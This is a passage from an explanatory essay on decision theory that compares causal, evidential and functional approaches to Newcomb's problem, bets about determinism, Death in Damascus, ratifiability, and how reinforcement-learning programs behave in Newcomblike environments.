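Leong thinks FDT still contains an inconsistency, because the agent supposes that a fixed function has an output that it doesn't have. He proposes that she instead imagine a slightly different function that does have that output, and substitute it for her own wherever hers appears, including in the predictor's model of her. Every history she considers is then possible. The new function has to resemble hers in certain ways, but Leong hasn't worked out which.

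He also distinguishes two questions. An outside observer can ask which choice leads to the most money. To the observer, players who take one box and players who take both are equally possible, and those who take one do better. An agent who knows her own code completely asks which choice leads to the most money *for an agent with that code*, and only one choice is consistent with what she knows. A causal theorist could object that the observer is comparing different people who faced different boxes, rather than the options open to any one of them.

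### Whether there is a choice at all

The remaining response is that the player isn't free to choose. People were still defending this view in online debates in early 2026. They argue that if someone can predict an act better than chance, however hard the agent tries to be unpredictable, the agent isn't free with respect to that act. On this view, asking what she should do is like asking what a circuit should output when its wiring already determines the output.

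On this view, a predictable act can still be free. Anyone can predict that a neighbour will get out of bed tomorrow, because he isn't trying to prove them wrong. But suppose he stands to lose $100,000 if somebody can predict which side of the bed he gets out of, and the predictions are still right more than three quarters of the time for a month. On this view, he wasn't choosing freely. In another version of the argument, the player makes her real choice before the predictor examines her, and only carries it out in front of the boxes.

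Compatibilists, who think freedom is compatible with determinism, reply that deliberation still produces the choice even if its outcome is determined. A calculator given 71 + 12 was always going to display 83, but it displays 83 because it adds the numbers. In the same way, the player's deliberation settles what she does, and the forecast is right only because it matches the result. The player still has to deliberate to find that result, even if the predictor already knows it.

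Critics answer that nobody discusses what a calculator *should* display, and that choosing means being able to do something else up to the last moment. But unlike a calculator, the player compares her options by what she wants, and would act differently if she wanted something else. That seems enough for advice to have a point.

The no-choice view may also rule out too many choices. If determinism is true, someone who knew enough could predict whether any of us will take an umbrella. It would be odd if our decisions were real only because nobody had predicted them, since a person's brain works the same way whether or not someone has predicted what she will do.

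Some people who doubt that the player is free still recommend taking both boxes. They argue that if she isn't free, it doesn't matter what she seems to choose, and if she is free, taking both is better. This argument leaves out what she can expect to win if her choice is determined, which is a serious omission if she thinks it probably is.

Leong regards the no-choice view as one of two legitimate ways of looking at a decision. In *Reference Post*, he calls a problem *trivial* if only one option is consistent with its description. Every problem becomes trivial once its description specifies the agent and the world completely. From the Triviality Perspective, the answer to "what should the agent do?" is "the only thing the agent can do", which is true but useless. The Counterfactual Perspective adds imagined alternatives, using CDT, FDT or Leong's own method of forgetting.

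Leong thinks one can accept both perspectives but must not mix them. In his example, a student with an exam in a week reasons that the start of the universe already determined whether he will pass, so he may as well go to the beach. If the student is talking about what will actually happen, there is only one thing he will do and one result he will get. If he is considering alternatives, the result can vary with the act. He mixes the two perspectives by treating the act as open but the result as fixed.

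A one-boxer could accuse two-boxers of the same mistake, since they treat the choice as open and the forecast as fixed. A causal theorist can reply that studying affects the exam result, while choosing a box doesn't affect the forecast, so only the student is holding fixed something that his act would change. Any supposition rule holds some facts fixed while the act varies. Leong's warning shows what is wrong with fatalism, but it doesn't determine which facts to hold fixed.

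### Whether the two sides are playing different games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the four claims conflict because people have run two games together. (Benford is a physicist who wrote several papers with Newcomb. He recalls Newcomb saying that he would take one box, because "why fight a God-like being?")

Let *y* be the player's choice and *g* the forecast. There are two ways to break down the probability of any combination of them:

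P(y and g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y and g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Wolpert and Benford describe two players who make different assumptions about what they and the predictor control. Fearful assumes that the predictor controls how likely each forecast is given each choice, and that the player controls how likely each choice is. If the predictor is perfect, Fearful does best by being certain to take one box, and gets $1,000,000. Realist assumes that the predictor controls how likely each forecast is, and that the player controls how likely each choice is given the forecast. She can't see which forecast the predictor made, so she has to give each choice the same probability under both. She does best by taking both boxes, however likely each forecast is.

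The two games are incompatible. Suppose that the predictor is 90% accurate for both choices and that the player takes one box half the time. The combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

She takes one box 90% of the time when the forecast is one box but only 10% of the time when the forecast is both, so her choice varies with the forecast, which Realist's game forbids. In general, a predictor with accuracy *a* fits Realist's game only if *a*² = (1 − *a*)², so it can do no better than a coin toss. The exception is a player who always makes the same choice. Her choice can't vary with the forecast, but it determines how often the predictor makes each forecast, which only the predictor is supposed to control in Realist's game.

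The conflict therefore doesn't depend on the predictor being perfect. It also doesn't depend on the forecast coming first, because time doesn't appear in the equations. If the "forecast" came after the choice, from somebody who had been watching, Fearful would expect the observer to see what she did, and Realist would be sure she could hide it completely. Wolpert and Benford conclude that each game has a correct answer and that Newcomb's question doesn't specify which game the player is in. A player who could pick the game should pick Realist's only if she was more than 99.9% sure that the forecast was one box.

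Writing out the two sets of assumptions is useful, but Realist doesn't fairly represent a causal theorist. A CDT agent can accept that her choice and the forecast match 99% of the time, and she doesn't claim she can make them independent. She takes both boxes because she thinks the match is due only to a common cause. Wolpert and Benford say that their solution avoids controversial ideas such as causation, but without causation they can't express her position, since she and the one-boxer can agree on every probability in the table above and still disagree about what to do.

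### Bets about determinism

Arif Ahmed has devised bets that are strange in the same way as Newcomb's problem but use the laws of nature in place of a predictor. *Determinism* is the view that the laws, together with the complete state of the world at any one time, fix everything that happens at every other time.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism and also believes that she is free to choose. She has to take one of two bets on a proposition P, which is that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that she would now take Bet 2.

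| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true, and nothing Suzie does now affects the distant past or the laws. If her credence in P is *p*, CDT gives these values:

EU(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

EU(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

So CDT recommends Bet 1. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past didn't determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this in advance, so CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. An EDT agent takes Bet 2.

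This is harder for a causal theorist to defend than taking both boxes. A two-boxer can say that a full box and an extra $1,000 were available, even if hardly anybody gets both. Suzie can't say this about winning $10, because the past and the laws together rule it out.

Another of Ahmed's bets concerns the laws themselves. An agent is 90 per cent confident in a deterministic theory of physics and has to assert it or deny it. She gets 1 unit of utility for saying something true and nothing for saying something false. Suppose she is equally likely to assert or deny the theory, whether or not it is true. She should assert it, but Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* shows that CDT does not recommend this if it uses Lewis's counterfactuals.

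| | Probability | Value of asserting | Value of denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, and she will assert it | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory true, and she will deny it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory false | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The surprising entry is the 1 for denying in the top row. If she had denied the theory instead, a small miracle would first have broken the theory's laws, so her denial would have been true. For the same reason, asserting the theory has a value of 0 in the second row. The expected utility of asserting is therefore 0.45 and that of denying is 0.55, so CDT recommends denying a theory that she is 90 per cent sure of.

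One repair is to drop the miracles and say that if she had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. This gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases, but Kment describes a further bet where it gives the wrong one. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's, but the proposition is now that the *actual* state of the world yesterday, together with *whatever laws hold*, determines that she takes Bet 2. Someone who holds the laws fixed has to hold the truth of this proposition fixed too, so Bet 1 again looks $9 better, although it is again certain to lose.

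Determinism also weakens the argument from a well-informed adviser, such as the wife who can see into the glass-backed boxes. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, considers an adviser who knows everything that causally precedes the choice. If determinism is true, the adviser knows what the player will do. He can't work out how good the other act would be given everything he knows, because his knowledge rules that act out.

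### One supposition rule for two bets

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no supposition rule lets a causal theorist bet sensibly on the laws and still take both boxes.

Suppose an agent has credence above one half in a deterministic theory D. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and she may face either of two problems.

- *Betting on the laws*: raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She gets 1 unit if she is right and nothing otherwise.
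- *Newcomb on the past*: let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she now raises her hand. She gets a large amount M if H is true. She also gets a small amount T if she keeps her hand down.

The second problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. H corresponds to the full box, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. She has no causal influence over H or D. A causal theorist therefore says she should raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second, however small T is compared with M.

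P↑ stands for her probabilities when she supposes that she raises her hand, and P↓ for her probabilities when she supposes that she keeps it down.

1. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. So P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H).
2. To keep her hand down in the second problem, however small T is, she must think H at least as likely supposing that she keeps it down as supposing that she raises it. So P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H).
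3. If her hand stays down, H and D can't both be true. So P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D).
4. Putting these together, P↑(D) ≤ P↓(not D).
5. But endorsing D in the first problem is better only if P↑(D) > P↓(not D).

The last two lines contradict each other. The proof doesn't rely on miracles, causal diagrams or any other way of working out the probabilities, so it applies to every theory that averages utilities using a single supposition rule. EDT is consistent because an EDT agent endorses D and gives up the equivalent of two-boxing.

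Elga derives another result from the same facts. Causal theorists often advise agents to hold fixed whatever they can't influence. If the agent held both H and D fixed at her present credences, step 1 would give P(D) ≤ P(H) and step 3 would give P(H) ≤ P(not D). Her credence in D could then be at most one half, so anyone more confident than that in a deterministic theory can't follow the advice for both the past and the laws.

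Causal theorists sometimes blame awkward cases on the theory of counterfactuals rather than on CDT. Gallow makes this argument in *Decision and foreknowledge* about some cases in which an agent already knows the consequences of her choice. Elga's proof limits this defence for bets on determinism, because it shows that no theory of counterfactuals gives both of the answers that causal theorists want.

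### Replies on behalf of causal reasoning

James Joyce's reply resembles the no-choice view. If a deterministic theory is true, one of the agent's two options was never possible, so she isn't really facing a decision. She should therefore evaluate her options assuming that the theory is false, which makes the dominance argument sound. Kment objects with the following bet, offered to someone who is almost certain of determinism.

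| | Determinism true | Determinism false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | wins $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | loses $1,000,000 | wins $1 |

If she ignores the first column, she bets against determinism to gain a dollar and almost certainly loses a million. This seems a decisive objection to ignoring the column, and it applies equally to the argument that a player should take both boxes because nothing matters unless she is free.

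Sandgren and Williamson propose that agents give no weight to outcomes that they think would break the laws of nature. Suzie should then ignore the possibility of winning Bet 1 and the possibility of losing Bet 2. This leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. Kment gives a counterexample in which a coin with a 60 per cent chance of landing tails was tossed yesterday. Raising her hand wins $1 if either the past determined that she would keep it down or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if both the past determined that she would keep it down and the coin landed tails. Either bet could be won or lost without breaking any laws, so the proposal excludes no outcomes. CDT then favours raising her hand, because that bet wins whenever the other one does. Yet if she believes in determinism, raising her hand wins only if the coin landed heads, with a probability of 0.4,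 while keeping it down wins with a probability of 0.6.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts both answers that causal theorists want. She rejects Elga's assumption that the agent uses the same credences in both problems. The agent may start with the same credences, but the prizes differ, and her credences can change as she makes up her mind. In the first problem, she comes to expect that she will raise her hand, and therefore that the past determined that she would. In the second, she comes to expect the opposite. Her credences in the two problems therefore differ by the time she acts, so Elga's inequalities no longer describe one set of probabilities. If she is offered both bets at once, the combined payoffs create a new problem. Keeping her hand down no longer dominates unless T is larger than the prize for being right about D, so CDT is not committed to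 it.

Fusco is right that the proof needs a shared set of credences, but it is less clear that changing them gives both answers. Suppose the agent in the first problem is now certain that she will raise her hand, and is 90 per cent confident in D. If the past would have been the same had she kept her hand down, then D would have been false and denying it would certainly have paid. That makes denying D worth 1 and endorsing it only 0.9. So endorsing D is better only if she holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, but in the second problem she has to hold the past fixed to favour keeping her hand down. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and thinks an agent can decide without knowing, but the answer seems to matter in these two bets.

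Kment gives up two-boxing in cases like Elga's second problem. Kment holds that an agent should never consider worlds that conflict with facts she is certain her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. She should evaluate each act on the assumption that the past and the laws allow it. Suzie therefore evaluates Bet 1 by supposing that the past allowed her to take it, in which case P is false and she loses $1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 wins $1.

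Suppose the agent who is 90 per cent confident in a theory of physics could perform either act if the theory is false. The situations that allow her to assert it then have a total probability of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the theory is true in 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82 per cent, of them. By the same calculation, denying it has an 18 per cent chance of being right, so she asserts it.

The rule doesn't always favour the likelier theory. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the theory is true and the past determines that she will deny it, a 10 per cent chance that it is true and the past determines that she will assert it, and a 30 per cent chance that it is false and nothing determines what she will say. She is 70 per cent confident in the theory. But she can assert it only in the last two situations, where it has a 1 in 4 chance of being true. She can deny it only in the first and last, where it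 has a 1 in 3 chance of being false. Under Kment's rule, she should therefore deny it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but many people will not.

The rule amounts to a mixture of EDT and CDT:

U(a) = d × EU under EDT + (1 − d) × EU under CDT

Here *d* is the agent's credence that the past and the laws determine whether she performs the act, given that they allow it. She calculates the EDT value assuming that they do determine it, and the CDT value assuming that they don't. The formula looks like MacAskill's weighting rule, but the weights measure her confidence in determinism, not in the two theories.

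If the predictor is 99% accurate and the player is certain of determinism, she takes one box, as EDT recommends. If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, she takes both, as CDT recommends. The switch between the two is oddly abrupt. If she thinks the past gives one of the acts a 99.99% or even a 99.9999% chance, without knowing which act, she should still take both boxes, but she should take only one if she thinks the past makes one of the acts certain.

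Kment replies that the jump reflects a real change in the relevant credences. If the past almost determines her choice, both acts remain possible, so assuming that one of them is possible reveals nothing about the box. If the past determines it completely, only the act she performs is possible, so the same assumption reveals almost everything. That explains the jump, although it still seems strange that so much depends on a difference she could never detect by experience.

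Hardly anyone is certain whether determinism is true, and even a small credence in it can be enough to favour taking one box. Suppose the player has a 10 per cent credence in determinism and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Given that one-boxing is possible, her credence that something determines her choice is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5 per cent. By Kment's rule, one box is then worth about $526,000 and both boxes about $475,000. If the other figures stay the same, she should take one box whenever her credence in determinism is above about 0.2 per cent.

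## When leaning towards an act changes its value

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent prefers taking both boxes no matter how likely she thinks she is to do so. In other problems with predictors, an agent's preference can change as she grows more confident that she will perform one act. The other act starts to look better, so reaching a decision removes her reason for it.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 article, which borrows it from an old story. A man in Damascus knows that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride overnight to Aleppo. Death has already forecast which city the man will be in and chosen that city, and the man survives only if he is in the other one. Suppose that the forecast is right 99% of the time, that survival adds 1,000 to the man's utility, and that the journey subtracts 1.

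If the man is sure he will stay in Damascus, he thinks Death is 99 per cent likely to be there. A CDT agent uses that probability for both acts, so staying is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and going to Aleppo is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989, which gives him a strong reason to go. But if he becomes sure he will go, he thinks Death is probably in Aleppo, and staying then has the higher value.

| | Value of staying | Value of going |
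|---|---|---|
| He is sure he will stay | 10 | 989 |
| He is sure he will go | 990 | 9 |

If *g* is his credence that he will go, his probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.99*g* + 0.01(1 − *g*), or 0.01 + 0.98*g*. So:

EU(stay) = 10 + 980g

EU(go) = 989 − 980g

The two acts are each worth 499.5 when *g* is 979 ÷ 1,960, or about 0.4995. The man should go if his credence is lower than that and stay if it is higher. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes that CDT seems to rule out the only two options he has.

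An EDT agent doesn't have this problem, because the probability of meeting Death given each act stays the same throughout his deliberation. Staying is worth 10 and going is worth 9, so he stays and avoids the journey. An FDT agent also stays if Death made the forecast by modelling his decision procedure. A causal theorist will find this hard to accept, because a man who knows he is about to stay could raise his chance of survival from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100 by going.

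Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have proposed that a decision rule should use only quantities to which the agent has "stable access". *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies this requirement to a related problem, in which tentatively deciding on one box makes two boxes look better, and finds that CDT's expected utilities don't meet it. They don't meet it in Damascus either, because once the man has decided to go for the sake of the 989, going is worth 9. The requirement explains why he shouldn't rely on the 989, but it doesn't give a causal theorist anything to use instead.

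### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey suggested that agents should make only *ratifiable* choices. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the others once the agent is sure she will perform it. To reconcile EDT with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, Jeffrey distinguished deciding on an act from performing it. The decision already provides the evidence about the forecast, so a player who has decided on one box expects it to be full, and would expect to gain another $1,000 if she took both after all. So one-boxing isn't ratifiable and two-boxing is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later accepted that requiring ratifiability doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

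Other philosophers, including William Harper and Paul Weirich, adapted ratifiability to CDT. Ratifiability doesn't help the man in Damascus, because once he is sure of either going or staying, the other looks better.

Harper's remedy is to let the man use a random device. Suppose Death can foresee the odds but not the result, and picks each city with the same probability as the man does. A device with a 49.95 per cent chance of sending him to Aleppo is then ratifiable, because once he is sure he will use it, staying, going and using the device are all worth 499.5. An ordinary coin would not be ratifiable, because once he was sure he would toss it, staying would be worth 500 and going 499, so he would rather stay than toss it.

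Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, lists several problems with this remedy. Somebody could impose a penalty for randomising. The agent can also use the device and then ignore the result, which reopens the original question. And some unstable problems don't involve a predictor. If the danger comes from a medical condition the agent may already have, tossing a coin doesn't make the condition less likely.

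### Why maximising may not be enough

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that "maximise expected utility" is an insufficient rule when choosing an option changes what the options are worth. His argument grants the causal reading of the rule and the requirement that the choice be ratifiable. Death in Damascus shows that there may be no ratifiable act. In a second game, the Nice Demon, an agent gets 1 for choosing A if the predictor foresaw A, 2 for choosing B if the predictor foresaw B, and nothing otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable, but B is clearly the better choice with a reliable predictor. In a third, the Shell Game, the only ratifiable act seems to be the wrong one:

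| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B | Predictor foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Choose C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

An agent who is sure the predictor is accurate knows that A will get her 1 and C will get her 20. Yet C isn't ratifiable, because once she is sure she will choose C, she would expect 200 from B.

Harper says the agent should choose whichever ratifiable option has the highest expected utility at the last moment before she decides. Weirich objects that this expected utility is out of date as soon as she decides. An agent who happened to lean towards A in the Nice Demon case would value A more highly at that last moment, and so would choose it and get only 1.

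Weirich's own rule has two steps. For each act, the agent first imagines being sure she will perform it and asks whether another act would then be better. If so, she discards the imagined act, unless a chain of similar switches, each to an act at least as good, would lead her back to it. She then picks, from the acts that remain, the one that is worth most given that she performs it.

In Damascus, being sure of staying makes going look better, and being sure of going makes staying look better, so the man discards neither. Staying is then worth 10 and going 9, so he stays. In Newcomb's problem, being sure of taking one box makes taking both look better, but being sure of taking both doesn't make taking one look better, so the player discards one-boxing and takes both. The rule also picks B in the Nice Demon and C in the Shell Game.

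The second step compares acts much as EDT does. Weirich defends this by arguing that an agent has two goals, to bring about good consequences and to have a good life overall, and that the first has priority. When pursuing the first only leads her from one act to another and back again, she can use the second to decide. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on sharing Weirich's intuitions about the cases. Weirich notes that Ellery Eells had the opposite intuition about a game much like the Shell Game.

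### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which the agent's beliefs and preferences adjust to each other. As Huttegger describes it, the agent's credence that she will perform an act is evidence about the world, which affects the expected utility of each act. The new expected utilities are evidence about what she will choose, so she revises her act credences and the process repeats. In Skyrms's model, her credence in an act rises while that act looks better than the alternative and falls while it looks worse.

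One version multiplies the agent's credence in each act by that act's expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility of all the acts, weighted by her credences in them. Suppose the man in Damascus starts with a credence of 0.3 that he will go.

| Round | Credence in going | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 304 | 695 |
| 2 | 0.4949 | 495 | 504 |
| 3 | 0.4994 | 499.4 | 499.6 |

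He approaches 0.4995, where the two acts are equally good and further thought changes nothing. If he began by leaning towards Aleppo, he would reach the same point from above.

Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both hold that rational deliberation in problems like this can end in such a state rather than in a preference for one act. The 0.4995 is the man's own credence, not the setting of a random device, and he still has to be in one city or the other tomorrow. Joyce thinks he may pick either, because neither is better by his final beliefs. The man knows that he will regret his choice once he has made it. Arntzenius, unlike Joyce, thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the choice.

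Schwarz considers a related idea, that the agent in an unstable problem ought to be undecided. On this view, the main job of decision theory is to recommend a state of decision or indecision rather than an act. This describes the man's predicament well, but he will still wake up in one place or another even if he stays undecided.

Deliberation of this kind can also bring EDT closer to CDT. In Huttegger's model, as an EDT agent deliberates, she takes in the evidence that her acts provide, and she ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) shows that an agent in the same model fails to reach a decision in Death in Damascus, and that reconciling the two theories there requires more questionable assumptions.

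### The psychopath button

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT gives the wrong answer in problems of this kind. In his best-known case, a woman can press a button that will kill every psychopath. She would like a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather stay alive, and she believes that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, and that refraining is worth 0. Her credence that she is a psychopath is 5 per cent if she is sure she will refrain and 95 per cent if she is sure she will press.

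EU(press), sure she will refrain = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

EU(press), sure she will press = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85

If she begins by thinking she will almost certainly refrain, CDT ranks pressing higher. Egan thinks she should obviously refrain. He didn't conclude that EDT is correct, because he thinks both theories have fatal problems, as Neuteboom explains in *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*

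The causalist reply is that Egan stops the deliberation too early. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) argues that Egan misapplies CDT by making the agent commit herself before she has processed all the available information about what her acts will cause. Joyce distinguishes evaluating an act from acting on the evaluation. CDT requires the agent to evaluate her acts by her present beliefs, but she should act on the result only if those beliefs include all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, and she can be confident on the basis of them that she will do whatever comes out best.

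The woman's first ranking fails the second condition. Pressing looks better only while her credence that she is a psychopath is below 10 per cent, which requires her credence that she will press to be below 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. If she expects to do what is best, she can't rank pressing first and still think she is that unlikely to press. She has to keep deliberating until her credence that she will press reaches 1 in 18, where pressing and refraining are both worth 0.

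Joyce works through another of Egan's cases. An assassin could improve the world by shooting a tyrant, but 30 per cent of people in his position have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 if he hits and −10 if he misses, and not shooting is worth 0. He starts with a 28 per cent credence that he will shoot and a 30 per cent credence that he has the lesion, so the expected value of shooting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. But shooting would raise his credence in the lesion to 75 per cent. Deliberation ends when his credence in the lesion is 50 per cent and the two acts are equally good.

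His credence that he will shoot could then be 60 per cent, if he keeps his view of how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, or 40 per cent, if he keeps his view of how strongly the lesion affects who shoots. Joyce associates the first answer with a belief that one's will is free of such causes and the second with compatibilism. He prefers the second but has no decisive argument for it.

So on this version, CDT permits the woman to press the button but doesn't require it, since Joyce allows an agent to pick any act that still has some probability at the stable point. This still conflicts with Egan's claim that pressing is irrational. The permission looks worse in a case from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, where a player chooses one of three boxes and a demon has foreseen which.

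| | Demon foresaw red | Demon foresaw green | Demon foresaw transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Suppose the demon is never wrong. The player's deliberation is stable when her credence is two thirds that she will take the red box and one third that she will take the green box. At those credences, each box is worth £110 according to CDT, so she may take the green one. But everyone who takes the green box leaves with £70, when they could have had £100 for certain.

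Some philosophers defend CDT without relying on a stable point. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if ordinary Newcomb problems don't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. A causalist who willingly takes both boxes expecting $1,000 has already accepted that a rational act can be bad news. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, suggests treating decision theory as a theory of rational decisions rather than rational acts, because a decision can change what an agent believes even apart from the act that follows.

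Gallow and David Barnett instead change the rule, proposing *degrees* of ratifiability. With two options, the agent imagines being sure she will choose a given option, and subtracts the value the alternative would then have from the value the chosen option would have. She does this for each option and prefers the one with the higher result.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay: 10 − 989 = −979 | Go: 9 − 990 = −981 |
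| Psychopath button | Refrain: 0 − 5 = −5 | Press: −85 − 0 = −85 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes: +1,000 | One box: −1,000 |

So the man stays, the woman refrains, and the player takes both boxes. A causalist who shares Egan's intuition should welcome these verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Spencer's objection that the proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to perform and that has better prospects than every alternative. It also cites Gallow's later argument that any theory that removes the instability must reject a form of dominance reasoning, and dominance is the usual argument for taking both boxes.

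### A sale that costs causal theorists money

The man in Damascus is in trouble whatever he does. In Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, the agent can walk away unharmed, but CDT recommends against it. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

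A buyer finds $3 in his box only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly, so on average he receives 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar. An EDT agent therefore keeps his money. A CDT agent reasons from what is already in the boxes. The seller left at most one box empty, so the agent's probabilities that each box is full add up to at least 1, and he must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him, so he buys it for $1 and loses 25 cents on average.

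Suppose the seller makes her predictions on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so under CDT he should pay. He is then certain to be 20 cents worse off, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A causal theorist might doubt that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss if she adjusts the prize. At 55% accuracy, she could put in $2.10 instead of $3, and the buyer would value one box at $1.05 or more but receive about $0.95 on average. People are often that predictable. By October 2020, an online rock, paper, scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a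 deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee or respond to this, he finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But under ordinary CDT, he never prefers tossing the coin to taking the better box. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss it.

The defence that CDT was never meant for such cases is awkward, because its supporters introduced it to deal with Newcomb's problem. A causalist could instead accept the loss, on the grounds that agents often judge a choice differently before and after some event. For example, an agent might pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor studies her, and prefer both boxes afterwards. But nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the simple sale involves only one choice.

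The remedies that changed the answer in Damascus do not all help here. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable, because if he were sure of choosing any one of them, a box he isn't buying would seem worth more than its price. Deliberation doesn't protect him either. He ends up leaning equally towards the two boxes and expecting to gain at least 50 cents from whichever he buys, but buyers in that state still lose 25 cents on average. Schwarz notes in *More troublesome sequential choices* that Oesterheld and Conitzer aim their argument at "orthodox CDT", but the loss remains on this less orthodox version.

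Weirich's rule does better. When the buyer is sure he will buy a box, keeping his dollar looks better, but when he is sure he will keep the dollar, buying a box looks better. He therefore discards none of the three options and picks the one worth most given that he chooses it, which is to buy nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, dropping the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. He could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each purchase by the set on which it does worst. He then buys nothing, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better on every set. But he turns down both of two nearly opposite bets, which some philosophers think a rational agent should never do. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the sale as a devastating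 counterexample to CDT in its usual form, and think a causalist must either make a substantial change like this or give up two-boxing.

### What learning programs settle on

An agent could also face these problems without any explicit theory and learn from the results. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Their programs keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. The rewards depend on both the action and the program's *policy*, the probability with which it takes each action. Bell and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars. If other drivers know that these cars are always cautious, they may cut in more often, which makes caution less rewarding as a policy than it looked in a trial.

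Their main theorem is that such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate once its policy settles. The proof is that if the program settled on a policy under which some other action had a higher value, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would switch.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a program that takes one box with probability *p* earns an average of 10*p* when it takes one box and 10*p* + 5 when it takes both. Always taking one box therefore earns 10 a round, and always taking both earns 5. But for any fixed *p*, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. So if a program that keeps experimenting settles on a choice, it settles on taking both, which earns half as much as always taking one box. A program that stops experimenting too soon may keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both earns more at the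 same *p*.

This is compatible with Oesterheld's earlier result that an agent who repeats what has worked well ends up following EDT. Oesterheld's agent assigns a value to the thing it chooses, whereas these programs choose a policy but assign values to single actions. The outcome also depends on the predictor responding to the probabilities. If it instead forecast each action with a fixed accuracy, the programs would face an ordinary learning problem, and one-boxing would have the higher average.

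In Death in Damascus without the travel cost, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't follow this policy, so its behaviour never settles. Programs whose probability of choosing an action rises gradually with its estimate can do better. Bell and colleagues tested such programs on a version in which meeting Death earns 5 in Aleppo and nothing in Damascus, and escaping earns 10. The programs reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

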